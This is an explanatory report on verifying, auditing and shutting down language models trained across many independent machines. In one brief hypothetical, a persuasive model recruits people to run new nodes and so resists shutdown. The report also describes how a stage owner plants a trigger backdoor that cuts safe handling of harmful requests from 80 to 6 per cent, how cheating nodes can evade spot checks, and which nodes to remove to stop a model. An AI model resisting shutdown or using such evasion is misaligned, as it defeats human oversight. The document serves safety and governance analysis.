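Node owners earn money for calculations that nobody watches. An owner could save electricity by returning random numbers or old results, or use a cheaper card by storing the weights less precisely. The simplest check is to send the same input to another node with the same stage and compare the results. Nodes with the same stage normally process different text, so checking everything this way doubles the work.

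Honest nodes can also get different results, because computers round numbers and the order of a sum affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Graphics cards split long sums into parts and add them in an order that depends on the card, the software and how many requests the card is handling at once. The order slightly changes the result, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and every later token then builds on a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same question 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to choose the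 most likely token every time. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a comparison of 12 combinations of hardware and settings, in which the answers of reasoning models diverged within about 100 tokens on almost every problem.

An auditor therefore has to make all machines round in the same way or accept small differences.

### Settling disputes with exact results

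*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) fixes the order of every addition so that different types of machines produce identical numbers when they do the work correctly. Any difference between their results then proves that somebody did the work wrongly, and a referee with little computing power can find out who.

Suppose two companies each train the same model from the same starting weights. Both save checkpoints and send a referee a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if any digit in the file changes. If the final hashes differ, the referee finds the first checkpoint where the companies' hashes disagree. The companies repeat the training between that checkpoint and the one before, saving checkpoints more often, until they have narrowed the dispute to a single training step. They then compare hashes of each operation within that step. The referee repeats only the first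 operation where the inputs match but the outputs don't, and so learns which company made the mistake.

With 20 checkpoints in each round, the companies repeat less than 6 per cent of the training. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources it takes to run the model. One honest company guarantees the right result even if all the others cheat. But if all the companies agree on the same false result, no dispute arises and nobody checks it.

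Fixing the order of additions slows the machines. On an Nvidia A100 processor, a Llama model with a billion weights took 58 per cent longer to run and 67 per cent longer to train. On the smaller T4, training took 374 per cent longer. Since at least two parties each do all the work, training uses at least 3.3 times the usual machine time on the A100 and 9.5 times on the T4.

Arun and colleagues tested only programs that run on a single processor and left divided models to future work. In a 20-stage network, a second replica could repeat one stage's calculation, but it would need the same weights and incoming activations as the suspected node.

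Newer methods need less extra computing time to produce exact results when a model is only answering questions. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* cites one method that slows the multiplication of large tables by about 20 per cent but works only between processors of the same type. Its own method gives identical results on different types for the operations that make up most of the computation. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text at full speed, periodically recalculates it in a fixed order, and returns to the last correct token if the two versions differ. The extra computing time affects only customers who need reproducible answers.

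Exact results matter most where money depends on the outcome. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a commercial system for checking answers, argues that if results differed by even one bit, it would be impossible to tell an honest disagreement from a dishonest one.

A node could instead attach a mathematical proof that it did the calculation correctly, which others could check without repeating the work. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself.

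### Allowing for small differences

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the other approach. Rounding mostly disturbs small activations, so it records only the 128 largest activations in the last layer, once every 32 tokens. Each record takes 258 bytes, and recording adds about a quarter of a millisecond per token. A checker later runs the same text through the model and compares the largest activations, allowing for small differences. Checking is much faster than generating the text, because a model can read a finished text all at once but has to generate it token by token.

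In tests by Ong and colleagues, the method detected every change of model, instruction or numerical precision, and never flagged an honest machine, even when the checker used a different type of card. They expect slight changes to the weights to be much harder to detect. A dishonest operator could also have a small model write the answer, then run the finished text through the large model to produce a valid record.

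Karvonen and colleagues address that trick by checking the choice of tokens. Language models usually choose among likely tokens at random. If the provider and the checker use the same random numbers, they should almost always choose the same token, and in tests they did so more than 98 per cent of the time. Within 300 tokens, the checker could almost perfectly distinguish honest providers from those that had stored the weights at only four bits each. The provider does no extra work, because the checker uses the answer itself as evidence. Smaller deviations were harder to detect when the two sides used different types of processor.

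| Method | Cost for the provider | Cost for the checker | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact results (Arun and colleagues) | 58 to 67 per cent more time on an A100 | a second full run | a false result that all providers agree on |
| Largest activations (Ong and colleagues) | 0.26 milliseconds and 8 bytes per token | one pass over the finished text | text from a cheaper model, slight changes to the weights |
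| Shared random numbers (Karvonen and colleagues) | none | one pass over the finished text | very small deviations on different hardware |
| Mathematical proof of a 13-billion-weight model | 986 seconds per token | 803 seconds per token | very little, but far too slow |

The two middle methods assume that the checker has the whole model. In the network with 20 stages, nobody has it, so the replicas of each stage would have to check one another. Morphing makes this harder because activations recorded before a morphing step don't match those that the changed weights produce. A replica must either repeat the work within 30 seconds or keep its old weights, which it is supposed to discard.

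### How large a deposit has to be

A network can check only some of the work if cheating is expensive enough. Long suggests that nodes pay a deposit, which they lose if a check finds a false result. Suppose a task costs a node 1 and pays 1.2, and the network checks 5 per cent of tasks at random. A cheat does no work and loses both the payment and a deposit of *D* if caught. The average profits per task are

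honest: 1.2 − 1 = 0.2

cheating: 0.95 × 1.2 − 0.05 × D = 1.14 − 0.05D.

Honesty pays better if 1.14 − 0.05*D* is less than 0.2, so the deposit must be more than 18.8. In general, it must exceed

cost ÷ chance of a check − payment.

If the network checked only 1 per cent of tasks, the deposit would have to exceed 98.8. Checking 20 per cent would lower that minimum to 3.8 but add a fifth to the work. If checks detected only half of all false results, checking 5 per cent of tasks would deter cheating only as much as reliably checking 2.5 per cent, and the minimum deposit would rise to 38.8.

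The calculation assumes a separate deposit for each task. If one deposit of 18.8 covered 100 tasks, and a node could cheat on all of them before anyone checked, the node would save 100 in costs and lose about 25 on average. The deposit therefore has to grow with the amount of unchecked work. This favours rich participants over people with one graphics card, and Long counts the need to lock up money as a disadvantage of the scheme.

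Rounding differences can also make honest work fail a check. With a deposit of 18.8, each percentage point of checks that fail this way costs an honest node 0.01 per task, a twentieth of its profit. A network can reduce these failures by allowing larger differences, but that leaves more room for cheating.

A deposit deters only people who want to make money. Someone who wants to damage a model, or plant something in it, may consider 18.8 a reasonable price. They might do the assigned work correctly almost always, since they gain nothing by skipping it.

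### Sabotage by a single node

The crudest way for a node to sabotage training is to send useless numbers to the next stage. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against this on a language model with 600 million weights, divided into 16 stages with eight replicas each. A quarter of the nodes were malicious. Without a defence, nodes that sent only zeros left the model no better than random guessing.

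Researchers at Pluralis put trusted checkers between the stages. Each checker keeps running averages of the activations that pass through and the corrections that travel back, and flags nodes whose numbers differ too much from those averages. This requires far less computing power than repeating the work. The checkers caught more than 90 per cent of the nodes that falsified activations, whichever of 12 methods the nodes used. They did less well with nodes that falsified corrections, catching none in four of 12 tests. The undetected nodes did fairly little damage, raising the model's error from about 3.8 to between 3.9 and 4.0.

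The defence relies on honest checkers, honest nodes in the first and last stages, and more than half of the nodes in every other stage being honest. If saboteurs held 20 of the 200 places in the example network and places were assigned at random, they would have about a 2 per cent chance of filling at least half of some stage. With 50 places, the chance would be almost 80 per cent. The company's trainers could have run the checkers in Pluralis-8B, but activations no longer pass through the trainers in Pluralis-13B, so the checkers would need a new position in the network.

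A careful saboteur would leave the model's general performance intact and plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a question contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual word. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that the owner of one middle stage, who sees none of the text, can do this while a network adapts an existing model to a new task. They used a model of a billion weights split into four stages. With the trigger, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely fell from 80 to 6 per cent. The model learned its new task almost as well as before, so nobody watching its error would have noticed the backdoor. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60 per cent of harmful requests.

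These tests had only one node per stage, so the attacker's node could not be compared with replicas. The attacker could also prepare using the complete original model, as anyone could if a network adapts a public model. A node's owner would lack that advantage in a network that trains its own model from scratch and never releases it. Ersoy and colleagues did not test any defence designed for the attack, and Dolatabadi and colleagues write that their checkers don't address the threat of backdoors.

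Repeating the work exactly should reveal such tampering, because the altered weights would differ from those the assigned calculation produces. But spot checks could miss it. If a saboteur altered the weights ten times and the network checked 5 per cent of steps, the saboteur would have a 60 per cent chance of escaping every check.

Defences work much better when every node has a whole model. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied a network of 16 nodes, each with a complete public model. The nodes trained small adapters and averaged them with their neighbours'. One malicious node trained its adapter to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Averaging spread this behaviour to nodes that had never trained on such examples, and the worst affected refused 78 per cent of requests with the trigger.

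In the proposed defence, all the neighbours that receive an adapter test it with questions and then vote on whether to accept it. The test works without the trigger, because an adapter with this kind of backdoor imitates an example of a refusal far more readily than a clean adapter does. Without the defence, the malicious node's neighbours refused on average 48 to 63 per cent of requests containing the trigger. With the defence, they refused at most 2.2 per cent, and the nodes wrongly rejected no more than 4.7 per cent of honest adapters.

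The owner of a pipeline stage can't do the same, because a fragment can't answer questions by itself. A network could send test questions along a route that includes the suspect node, repeat them along the same route with only that node replaced, and compare the answers. Nobody seems to have tested how well this would find a backdoor.

### Testing the model through its gateway

Checking the nodes shows at best that they trained and ran the model as instructed. To find out what the model can do, an auditor can question it through the gateway like any other customer. This doesn't require access to the weights, and it works equally well however many owners the model is divided among.

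The auditor needs to know that customers get the same model it is testing, because the gateway's operator could send only the auditor's questions to a different model. Asking some of the questions through ordinary accounts makes the auditor harder to recognise. Karvonen and colleagues describe statistical tests for a similar problem, in which a customer suspects that a service is not running the model it advertises. One test uses only answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, and estimates whether the same model could have produced both sets. Another ranks each of the service's tokens by how likely the trusted copy was to choose it, which requires access to the copy's probabilities.

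A divided model may have no trusted copy to test against, so an auditor could collect answers during a supervised test, with several owners confirming which nodes are taking part, and compare them with answers bought anonymously later. A close match would make it unlikely that the gateway had switched to a very different model. It would not rule out a backdoor whose trigger appears in neither set of questions, and the tests would go out of date whenever the network trained the model further.

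### Committing to the weights

Hashes can connect a test more firmly to particular weights. Before the test, every owner publishes the hash of their fragment, which commits the owner to the weights without revealing anything useful about them. The auditor can then build a Merkle tree by hashing the 20 stages' hashes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until a single 32-byte hash represents the whole model. An owner can later prove that a fragment belongs to the audited model by supplying at most five other hashes. Arun and colleagues use such trees for their training checkpoints.

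The commitment records which weights an owner has promised to use, but the owner could still use others. To check, an auditor would have to pick some customers' questions at random and, for each stage, ask a second replica with the same hash to repeat the calculation. If the results match at every stage, and the last one matches the answer the customer received, that answer came from the audited model. This works only while the weights are fixed. During training, they change at every step, and replicas of the same stage may differ slightly until their weights are next averaged.

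Hashing is fast enough for auditing. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash a model of eight billion weights together with its training averages, so hashing a twentieth of it would take less than a second.

But morphing makes every commitment obsolete after 30 seconds. The model gives the same answers as before, but its fragments have different hashes. An auditor who compares the old and new hashes can't distinguish an honest morphing step from one in which an owner also planted a backdoor.

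Owners could show the auditor the random matrix used in each step. The auditor could then check the change, but would also build up a record that would let someone fit together fragments from different times. A mathematical proof could show that both sides of a boundary applied matching matrices without revealing them. *Unextractable Protocol Models* gives a time of about 0.05 seconds for a morphing step on an A100 processor, for a model of a billion weights. If proving the step took 10,000 times as long as running it, the proof would take over eight minutes. Most of that time goes into generating the random matrix. As a rough estimate, proving the multiplications alone might take about 25 seconds, which would still leave little of the 30 seconds before the next step.

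An auditor might instead record something that morphing doesn't change. Rotating a set of arrows preserves their lengths and the angles between them. If the network uses only rotations, morphing does the same for the columns or rows of many weight tables, depending on which side the matrix is applied to. A record of these lengths and angles would stay accurate through any number of steps, apart from small rounding errors. The auditor would have to allow for those errors and so might miss a very slight alteration. The record would also need protection, because it reveals much about the weights. No published scheme appears to use this idea or any other to commit owners to morphed fragments.

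### Looking inside a divided model

Testing a model's answers doesn't show how it reached them. Researchers often study this with probes, small calculations that they train to recognise something in the model's internal numbers, or activations, such as whether a question is about medicine. In a network without morphing, the owner of a stage could run a probe on that stage's activations for as long as the weights stayed fixed.

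Morphing changes some of these numbers but not others. In the earlier example with single numbers, an input of 1 crosses the boundary as 6 at step 0 and as 12 at step 1, but the second stage turns both into 24. A probe trained on the boundary values at step 0 would therefore be useless at step 1, while a probe trained on the second stage's result would keep working.

Each layer of a language model has two halves. The first, called attention, calculates a query, a key and a value for each token, and compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much of each value to use. The second half turns each token's numbers into another list of hidden values and then back. Each half adds its result to a running total, which skip connections carry through the model. The equations in *Unextractable Protocol Models* scramble the running total, but each half starts by multiplying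 that total by tables that undo the scrambling.

| Internal numbers | After a morphing step |
|---|---|
| Activations passed between stages | changed |
| Running total between the halves of a layer | changed |
| What each half adds to the running total | changed |
| Queries, keys and values | unchanged |
| How much each token draws on earlier tokens | unchanged |
| Hidden values in the second half | unchanged |

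This table is an inference from the construction, since the researchers did not test probes on a morphed model, and rounding would cause small differences. If the inference is right, an auditor could train a probe on the hidden values once and keep using it until the network trains the model further. A probe on the running total, a common choice, would need retraining after every step. With pure rotations, the auditor could still compare the running totals of two questions asked between the same two steps, because rotation preserves their lengths and the angle between them.

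The auditor would need help from at least one owner in every stage to inspect the whole model. Reading the weights would take the same number of owners, but for an inspection they could keep their weights, run the probe on their own machines and send only the output. Two replicas of the same stage should give matching outputs for the same question, so the auditor could compare them to catch an owner who invented results.

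Morphing also complicates checking whether a model has changed. Auditors normally ask the model the same questions again, but repeated inputs help a contributor fit old and new fragments together. Auditors could instead draw new questions from a large collection each time, though this makes it harder to tell a change in the model from a difference between the questions.

### Is a divided model more transparent?

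Long argued in 2024 that models trained on a decentralised network would be easier to trust than those of private companies. Companies keep their training text and methods secret, so their models may have hidden flaws, whether planted or accidental. In a decentralised network, the design, text and training methods would be public, as would any changes to them. He wrote that this openness would remove "this entire risk category".

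*Unextractable Protocol Models*, of which Long is a lead author, is much less optimistic. It acknowledges that its models "prevent the ability to inspect or disable model weights", and warns that this rules out safety evaluations and could help people run harmful services without fear of forensic analysis. It suggests that a varied group of participants should monitor the model together and that the network should continuously publish measurements of the model's behaviour.

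Long is right that a public recipe is valuable. Outsiders can search the training text for dangerous material, or check whether it contains the questions later used to test the model. They can train a smaller model on the same text to get some idea of what the large one may have learned. They can do none of this when a company publishes neither its training text nor its weights.

But the recipe only describes what the nodes were supposed to do. The owner in the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues changed neither the text nor the published code, so anyone reading them would have found nothing wrong. Long's claim that everyone would know of any alteration holds only if the network can verify every node's work, and no practical method yet does this for a large model divided among strangers. Even if the network could verify that every node followed the recipe, that would not reveal everything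 the model had learned from the public text.

The later warning is right that an outside investigator could not obtain the complete weights without the help of many owners. Some methods need all the weights, such as changing any part of the model to see how its behaviour responds. But the warning goes too far in suggesting that safety evaluations are impossible. Anyone can test the model's answers through the gateway, and willing owners could probably run probes on the numbers that morphing leaves unchanged.

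Outsiders can't inspect the weights of a company's private model, but the company's own researchers can. In a divided network where nobody keeps a full copy, there may be no such insiders. An inspection would depend on owners in every stage, who earn income from the model and could lose it if the auditor found something serious.

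## Stopping a model that runs on many machines

An auditor who finds something dangerous in a model can do little about it unless somebody can switch the model off. When one company serves the model, a single order to that company may be enough. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The government later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

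Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that even a company's model can't be stopped by unplugging one machine, because it runs on many computers. The government could stop these two models quickly because one company controlled all the computers.

### The no-off problem

Long gave the name "no-off problem" to the difficulty of stopping a model that many independent people run together. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but a model on a decentralised network keeps working as long as enough nodes stay online to hold it, and new nodes can replace those that leave. A model that was good at influencing people might even recruit them to run new nodes. It would not need to be self-aware, since its trainers could have designed it to do this. Long considers the no-off problem the most significant long-term risk of the kind of network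 his company wants to build.

Paying contributors makes the model harder to stop. Those who earn a share of its income lose that share if they leave, and newcomers have to turn down the same income to stay out. Departures can also raise the pay of those who stay. If 100 of 200 contributors leave and customers keep spending the same amount, the remaining 100 each earn twice as much.

Long writes that to stop a model, all participants must agree to withdraw their computers within a short time. That is true where everyone has a complete copy, but in the network with 20 stages and ten replicas, the ten owners of any one stage can stop it if they leave together. Pluralis could have stopped the Pluralis-8B run by itself, because it alone ran the first and last stages.

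### Does decentralisation still reduce the overall risk?

Despite the no-off problem, Long concludes that decentralised networks would make advanced AI safer overall. He argues partly that outsiders could see how the model was trained. This helps less than he suggests, because no network can yet verify all its nodes' work. He also expects less racing between companies, a fairer distribution of power between countries, and less misuse of copied weights.

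Companies neglect safety partly because they fear that a rival will get ahead. Long expects networks to attract far more computing power than any company has, which would make cooperating more rewarding than racing. His evidence is Bitcoin, whose miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, compared with the 0.24 gigawatts that would power the 350,000 Nvidia H100 processors Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. But mining involves none of the arithmetic that AI training needs, so the comparison shows only how much electricity people will use for a reward.

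Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) compares costs instead. Bitcoin's machines and buildings are worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a single one-gigawatt AI data centre. That would have been enough to train a leading model in 2025, but large companies were already building data centres of that size. The largest decentralised runs at the time had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the largest models. The computing power of decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading companies. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years, though Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to do so this decade.

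Until a decentralised network overtakes AI companies, it is one more competitor and gives them little reason to slow down. If a network did overtake them, a company could join it with its own data centres and become its largest owner. Long accepts that participants with more computing power would have more influence.

The argument about countries has a similar weakness. A small country that cannot afford to train a leading model could contribute computers to a shared one, but its share would be small if it had few computers. Long also objects that a few governments make rules for models that people everywhere use. A network that those governments could not control would free its users from rules they never chose. For the same reason, those governments could not enforce an order to shut it down, which is the no-off problem.

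Long's argument about copied weights is stronger. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it to ignore its safeguards, but in the network he describes, many participants would have to agree to change the model. This protection lasts only until someone extracts the weights, which 20 cooperating owners could do in the example network.

Long does not estimate how much any of these benefits would reduce the risk, or how much the no-off problem would increase it. The problem also differs in kind from the benefits, because people can correct many mistakes in how a model was built if they can first take it offline, and the no-off problem removes that option.

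### Random losses and chosen targets

A divided model keeps running as long as at least one replica of every stage is online. Suppose each node goes offline with probability *q*, independently of the others. A stage with *R* replicas loses them all with probability *q*<sup>R</sup>, so the chance that all *S* stages survive is

(1 − q<sup>R</sup>)<sup>S</sup>.

With ten replicas of each of 20 stages, the model has a 98 per cent chance of surviving the loss of half its nodes. If 90 per cent go offline, the chance is about 0.02 per cent. It is 50 per cent when about 71 per cent of the nodes, or 142 of the 200, are lost.

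The table compares three ways of dividing a model among 200 nodes.

| Share of nodes lost | 10 stages, 20 replicas | 20 stages, 10 replicas | 40 stages, 5 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | over 99.9 per cent | over 99.9 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 50 per cent | over 99.9 per cent | 98 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 99 per cent | 56 per cent | 0.06 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 27 per cent | 0.02 per cent | practically zero |

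Splitting the model into 40 stages instead of 20 doubles the number of owners needed to read it, but makes it much easier for random losses to stop it. If all 200 nodes had complete copies and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of losing them all would be about one in 1.4 billion.

The same formula applies to a government that can switch off every node in its own country. If half the nodes are there, spread at random among the 20 stages, the government has only a 2 per cent chance of stopping the model. Its chances are much better if the nodes have to be close together for fast connections. Pluralis, for example, routinely rejected machines outside North America for this reason.

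A network that survives may still become very slow. If the 20-stage network loses half its nodes, there is about a two-in-three chance that some stage will have two replicas or fewer left. The network could then run at no more than a fifth of its former speed. But new nodes can copy that stage's fragment from a surviving node, so the slowdown may not last.

Someone who knows which nodes store which stage can stop the model by taking only the ten replicas of one stage offline, whereas stopping 200 complete copies would require 200 removals. An investigator could get the addresses of a whole stage by running one ordinary node in a network like Pluralis-13B, where each node receives a list of the nodes in the next stage so that it can send them activations.

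The authorities must disconnect the ten nodes at almost the same time, because a newcomer can copy a fragment in minutes. If they disconnected one node a day, the network could easily replace each one.

### Saved copies and replacement stages

Switching off a computer doesn't erase its disk, so if one of the ten owners saved their fragment and reconnects, the missing stage becomes available again. To shut the model down permanently, all ten must delete their fragments or have them confiscated. Former participants may also have saved copies.

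Pluralis designed morphing to protect contributors' income, but it would also make a shutdown last longer, because only fragments from just before the shutdown would still fit together.

Anyone who has a complete checkpoint can restart the model on other computers, so stopping the model for good also means stopping everyone who has one. There is good reason to keep checkpoints, since without them an accident could destroy months of training.

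If nobody has a complete checkpoint, a divided model can be easier to stop than an openly released one. The ten owners of a stage can stop the model by taking that stage offline, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But the owners of the other 19 stages might train a replacement for the missing one, even without a saved copy of it. Removing two neighbouring stages would make this harder, and would require only 20 of the 200 nodes to go offline.

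Halting training is not enough once a model is dangerous, because the nodes still have the latest weights and can go on answering questions. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that governments would then need to control how people run the model, and that measures aimed at training would matter less.

### Levers and who has them

| Lever | Who has it | What it can stop | What it may miss |
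|---|---|---|---|
| Software and credentials | the coordinator | nodes that follow its rules | owners who change their software and together have every stage |
| Payments | whoever pays contributors, and exchanges that convert their tokens | nodes that run for profit | volunteers and owners with other funding |
| Gateway | its operator | customers' access | the nodes themselves, which can open another gateway |
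| Hosting | cloud companies | rented nodes, stored checkpoints and central directories | home computers and hosts abroad |
| Internet connections | internet providers | nodes with known addresses | nodes abroad or behind disguised addresses |
| Chip supply | chip makers and exporting governments | growth, and perhaps future chips remotely | machines already in use |

Where there is a coordinator, the fastest way to stop the model is for the coordinator to stop renewing the nodes' credentials. Companies are building similar controls for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can block the credentials an agent needs, either for a single request or for a whole company account.

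Stopping payments works more slowly, because owners choose when to leave. According to the survival formula, if 140 owners in the 20-stage network (70 per cent) left at random, the model would still have slightly better than even odds of surviving. Paying the ten owners of one stage to leave would stop the model, as long as nobody replaced them, and would be much cheaper than persuading 140 to go.

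Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this measure as ready to use, but notes that customers can move to another country and that suspension doesn't affect computers outside the cloud. Hosts may still have more power over a network than their share of its nodes suggests. For example, Pluralis's current directory runs on central infrastructure, so whoever hosts it could disrupt a network made up mostly of home computers.

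Internet providers could disconnect the ten nodes of a stage without affecting anyone else. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined the much broader option of shutting down the internet, along with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and the use of specialised AI against a rogue one. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that the study found none of the three reliable, and that a complete internet shutdown is nearly impossible without devastating economic damage. The study considered an AI that had already spread around the world. A divided model is more fragile because it stops whenever its nodes can no longer form a complete chain.

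The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should need a valid licence to run. Ansari describes a design with thousands of small security blocks on each chip. Each block controls an essential circuit and has an allowance that shrinks with use. If the allowance runs out before a new licence renews it, the block shuts off its circuit and the chip fails. In another proposal, a chip whose licence has expired slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed.

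Neither design would affect chips that people already own. Pluralis accepted home graphics cards, so a rule that covered only data-centre chips would also miss much of a network like Pluralis-8B. Whoever issued the licences could disable computers in other countries, and many governments would not accept that.

### Sabotage as an emergency brake

Outsiders could also stop a training run by joining it and sending bad contributions. Long suggests this as an emergency measure against a dangerous model. Saboteurs would have to spend a lot of money and keep rejoining, which normally would make no economic sense.

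The cost of sabotage depends on the network's checks. In the earlier example, a deposit of 18.8 made cheating no more profitable than honest work, so a saboteur who did no real work would still make an average profit of 0.2 per task. With a deposit of 100, the saboteur would lose 3.86 per task, nearly four times the cost of doing the work, though a government could afford that loss for a while.

Such an attack can ruin a model during training because bad corrections spread through the weights. But if the network has a checkpoint from before the attack, it can restart training from there.

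After training, false results can still ruin a model's answers, though they no longer change its weights. Suppose 20 of the 200 nodes send false activations and the network chooses its routes at random. Each of the 20 stages then has about a 90 per cent chance of using a node that sends correct activations, and all 20 stages do so only 12 per cent of the time. Most answers would be spoiled, whereas the network would run almost as well as before if the same 20 nodes went offline.

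Better verification protects a useful model from vandals, but it also stops anyone from using sabotage to shut down a dangerous one in an emergency. If the network can recognise every false result with little computation, it can discard the result and expel the node, however much money the saboteur has. Long writes that the only option left might then be to intervene outside the network, such as by physically disrupting its communications. The trusted checkers that Dolatabadi and colleagues tested already caught more than 90 per cent of nodes that falsified activations.

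### Attempts to stop real networks

Nobody appears to have tried to shut down a language model split across many machines against its owners' will. The closest comparisons are other networks in which many people's computers connect directly to each other.

Users of the music-sharing service Napster copied songs from one another's computers but found them through an index on the company's servers. After record companies sued, Napster shut down its network in July 2001. Gnutella, a rival released in 2000, passed searches from one user's computer to the next, so it had no central index for a court to close, and it kept running.

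Investigators have also broken up a peer-to-peer network from the inside. Gameover ZeuS was a criminal network of hundreds of thousands of hijacked computers that passed commands to one another. In 2014, the FBI and its partners sent the computers false lists of peers, so that they connected to the investigators' servers instead of to each other. This would be harder in Pluralis-13B without help from the company that runs the directory, because nodes sign their own directory entries.

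Cutting off access can reduce the use of a network without stopping it. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where payments come from. Its developers had given up the ability to change its core programs before the US Treasury imposed sanctions in August 2022. Afterwards, its website went offline and far fewer people used it, but the programs still worked. A divided model would be less resilient because none of its nodes can run the whole model alone, whereas every full Ethereum node can run these programs by itself.

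One organisation was able to halt transactions across Bittensor, a blockchain network with a reputation for decentralisation. On 2 July 2024, an attacker began emptying users' wallets at 7:06 pm UTC. The Opentensor Foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26 and put the network's validators behind a firewall 15 minutes later, according to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024). An earlier report, The Block's *Bittensor halts network after reported security attack on wallets* (2024), describes this as a deliberate halt by the core developers. The halt did not erase any models, and anyone with a complete copy of one on their own machine could have kept using it.

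### How far regulators can reach

Governments have focused on computing power because it is easier to find and restrict than software. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, which only a handful of companies make, and enough electricity to attract attention. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes decentralised training as a way to attack this bottleneck by having many small participants do the work instead of one large data centre.

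Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network might have no obvious place for a regulator to intervene and nobody clearly accountable. They still expect export controls on chips to matter, because new training methods reduce how often computers need to communicate but not how much computing power training requires. They also expect large companies to keep their lead, since those companies can adopt the same methods.

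Rules based on the size of a training run are easier to avoid. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a twentieth of that threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. If decentralised runs keep growing at the rate Epoch AI found, one could cross the threshold about a year after Covenant-72B.

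A developer could also hide a large run by dividing it among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a small one. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Ansari cites a calculation that training BLOOM could have passed as 58 separate runs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations each. Cloud companies could detect this more easily if they shared information about their customers.

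Programs that monitor data centres have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to disguise the training. They become less accurate when the work is spread over several providers. Home computers are even harder to monitor, because one graphics card uses only a few hundred watts and nobody reports what it is doing.

Ansari reviews 20 hardware measures. Those ready for use are mostly monitoring and administrative controls, such as cloud companies' records, inspections and export rules. Stronger measures, including remote off switches, still need research. Ansari also cites Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. Ansari takes this argument seriously and warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if decentralised methods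 keep improving.

Chip makers would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, and another four years to get them into enough machines. If they had started in April 2026, when Ansari's review appeared, the controls would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Decentralised training would catch up with the leading companies in mid-2031 if both of Epoch AI's growth trends continued. Epoch AI doubts it will happen so soon, but governments that want to rely on chips with off switches would have to require them well before anyone knows whether they are needed.

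## Ownership, possession and responsibility in law

A government that wants to shut down a model has to address its order to someone. For Anthropic's models in June 2026, that was a single company. If a model is divided, a court might have to decide separately who owns it, who possesses it and who is responsible for what it does. These can be three different parties even for an ordinary object. If a courier crashes a hired van, the hire company owns the van, the driver possesses it, and the driver's employer may have to pay for the damage.

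### Owning and possessing a model

Ownership is a bundle of rights, chiefly to possess a thing, use it, sell it and keep others away from it. The five powers describe what people can do with a model, whether or not they have the right to. A thief who copies all 20 fragments, for example, can read and run the model without owning it.

It is not certain that anyone can own weights as such. A node's operator may own the computer, but the weights on it are information. Copyright generally protects the creative work of human authors, and courts have not settled whether it covers numbers calculated by a training program. Trade secret law fits better, because it protects information whose value comes from being secret, as long as someone takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A 2016 EU directive defines the holder of a trade secret as whoever lawfully controls it. If a company serves a model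 from its own machines, the company is the holder. If 200 operators serve a model without a coordinator, each controls only a fragment, so they would need a contract to settle who owns the whole.

Possession depends on control. In *Henderson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court distinguished actual possession, which is direct physical control of a thing, from constructive possession, which is the power and intention to control a thing in someone else's custody. A person who stores goods in a friend's garage and can tell the friend what to do with them has constructive possession of the goods. Several people can possess a thing jointly if they share control of it.

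These rules developed around physical objects, and courts disagree about extending them to data. In *Your Response v. Datateam* (2014), a company that managed a customer's database refused to return it until the customer paid its bill. The English Court of Appeal held that the company had no right to withhold the database, because a database is not a physical thing that anyone can possess. On that view, an operator possesses a disk but not the weights on it. American prosecutors, however, regularly charge people with possessing illegal computer files.

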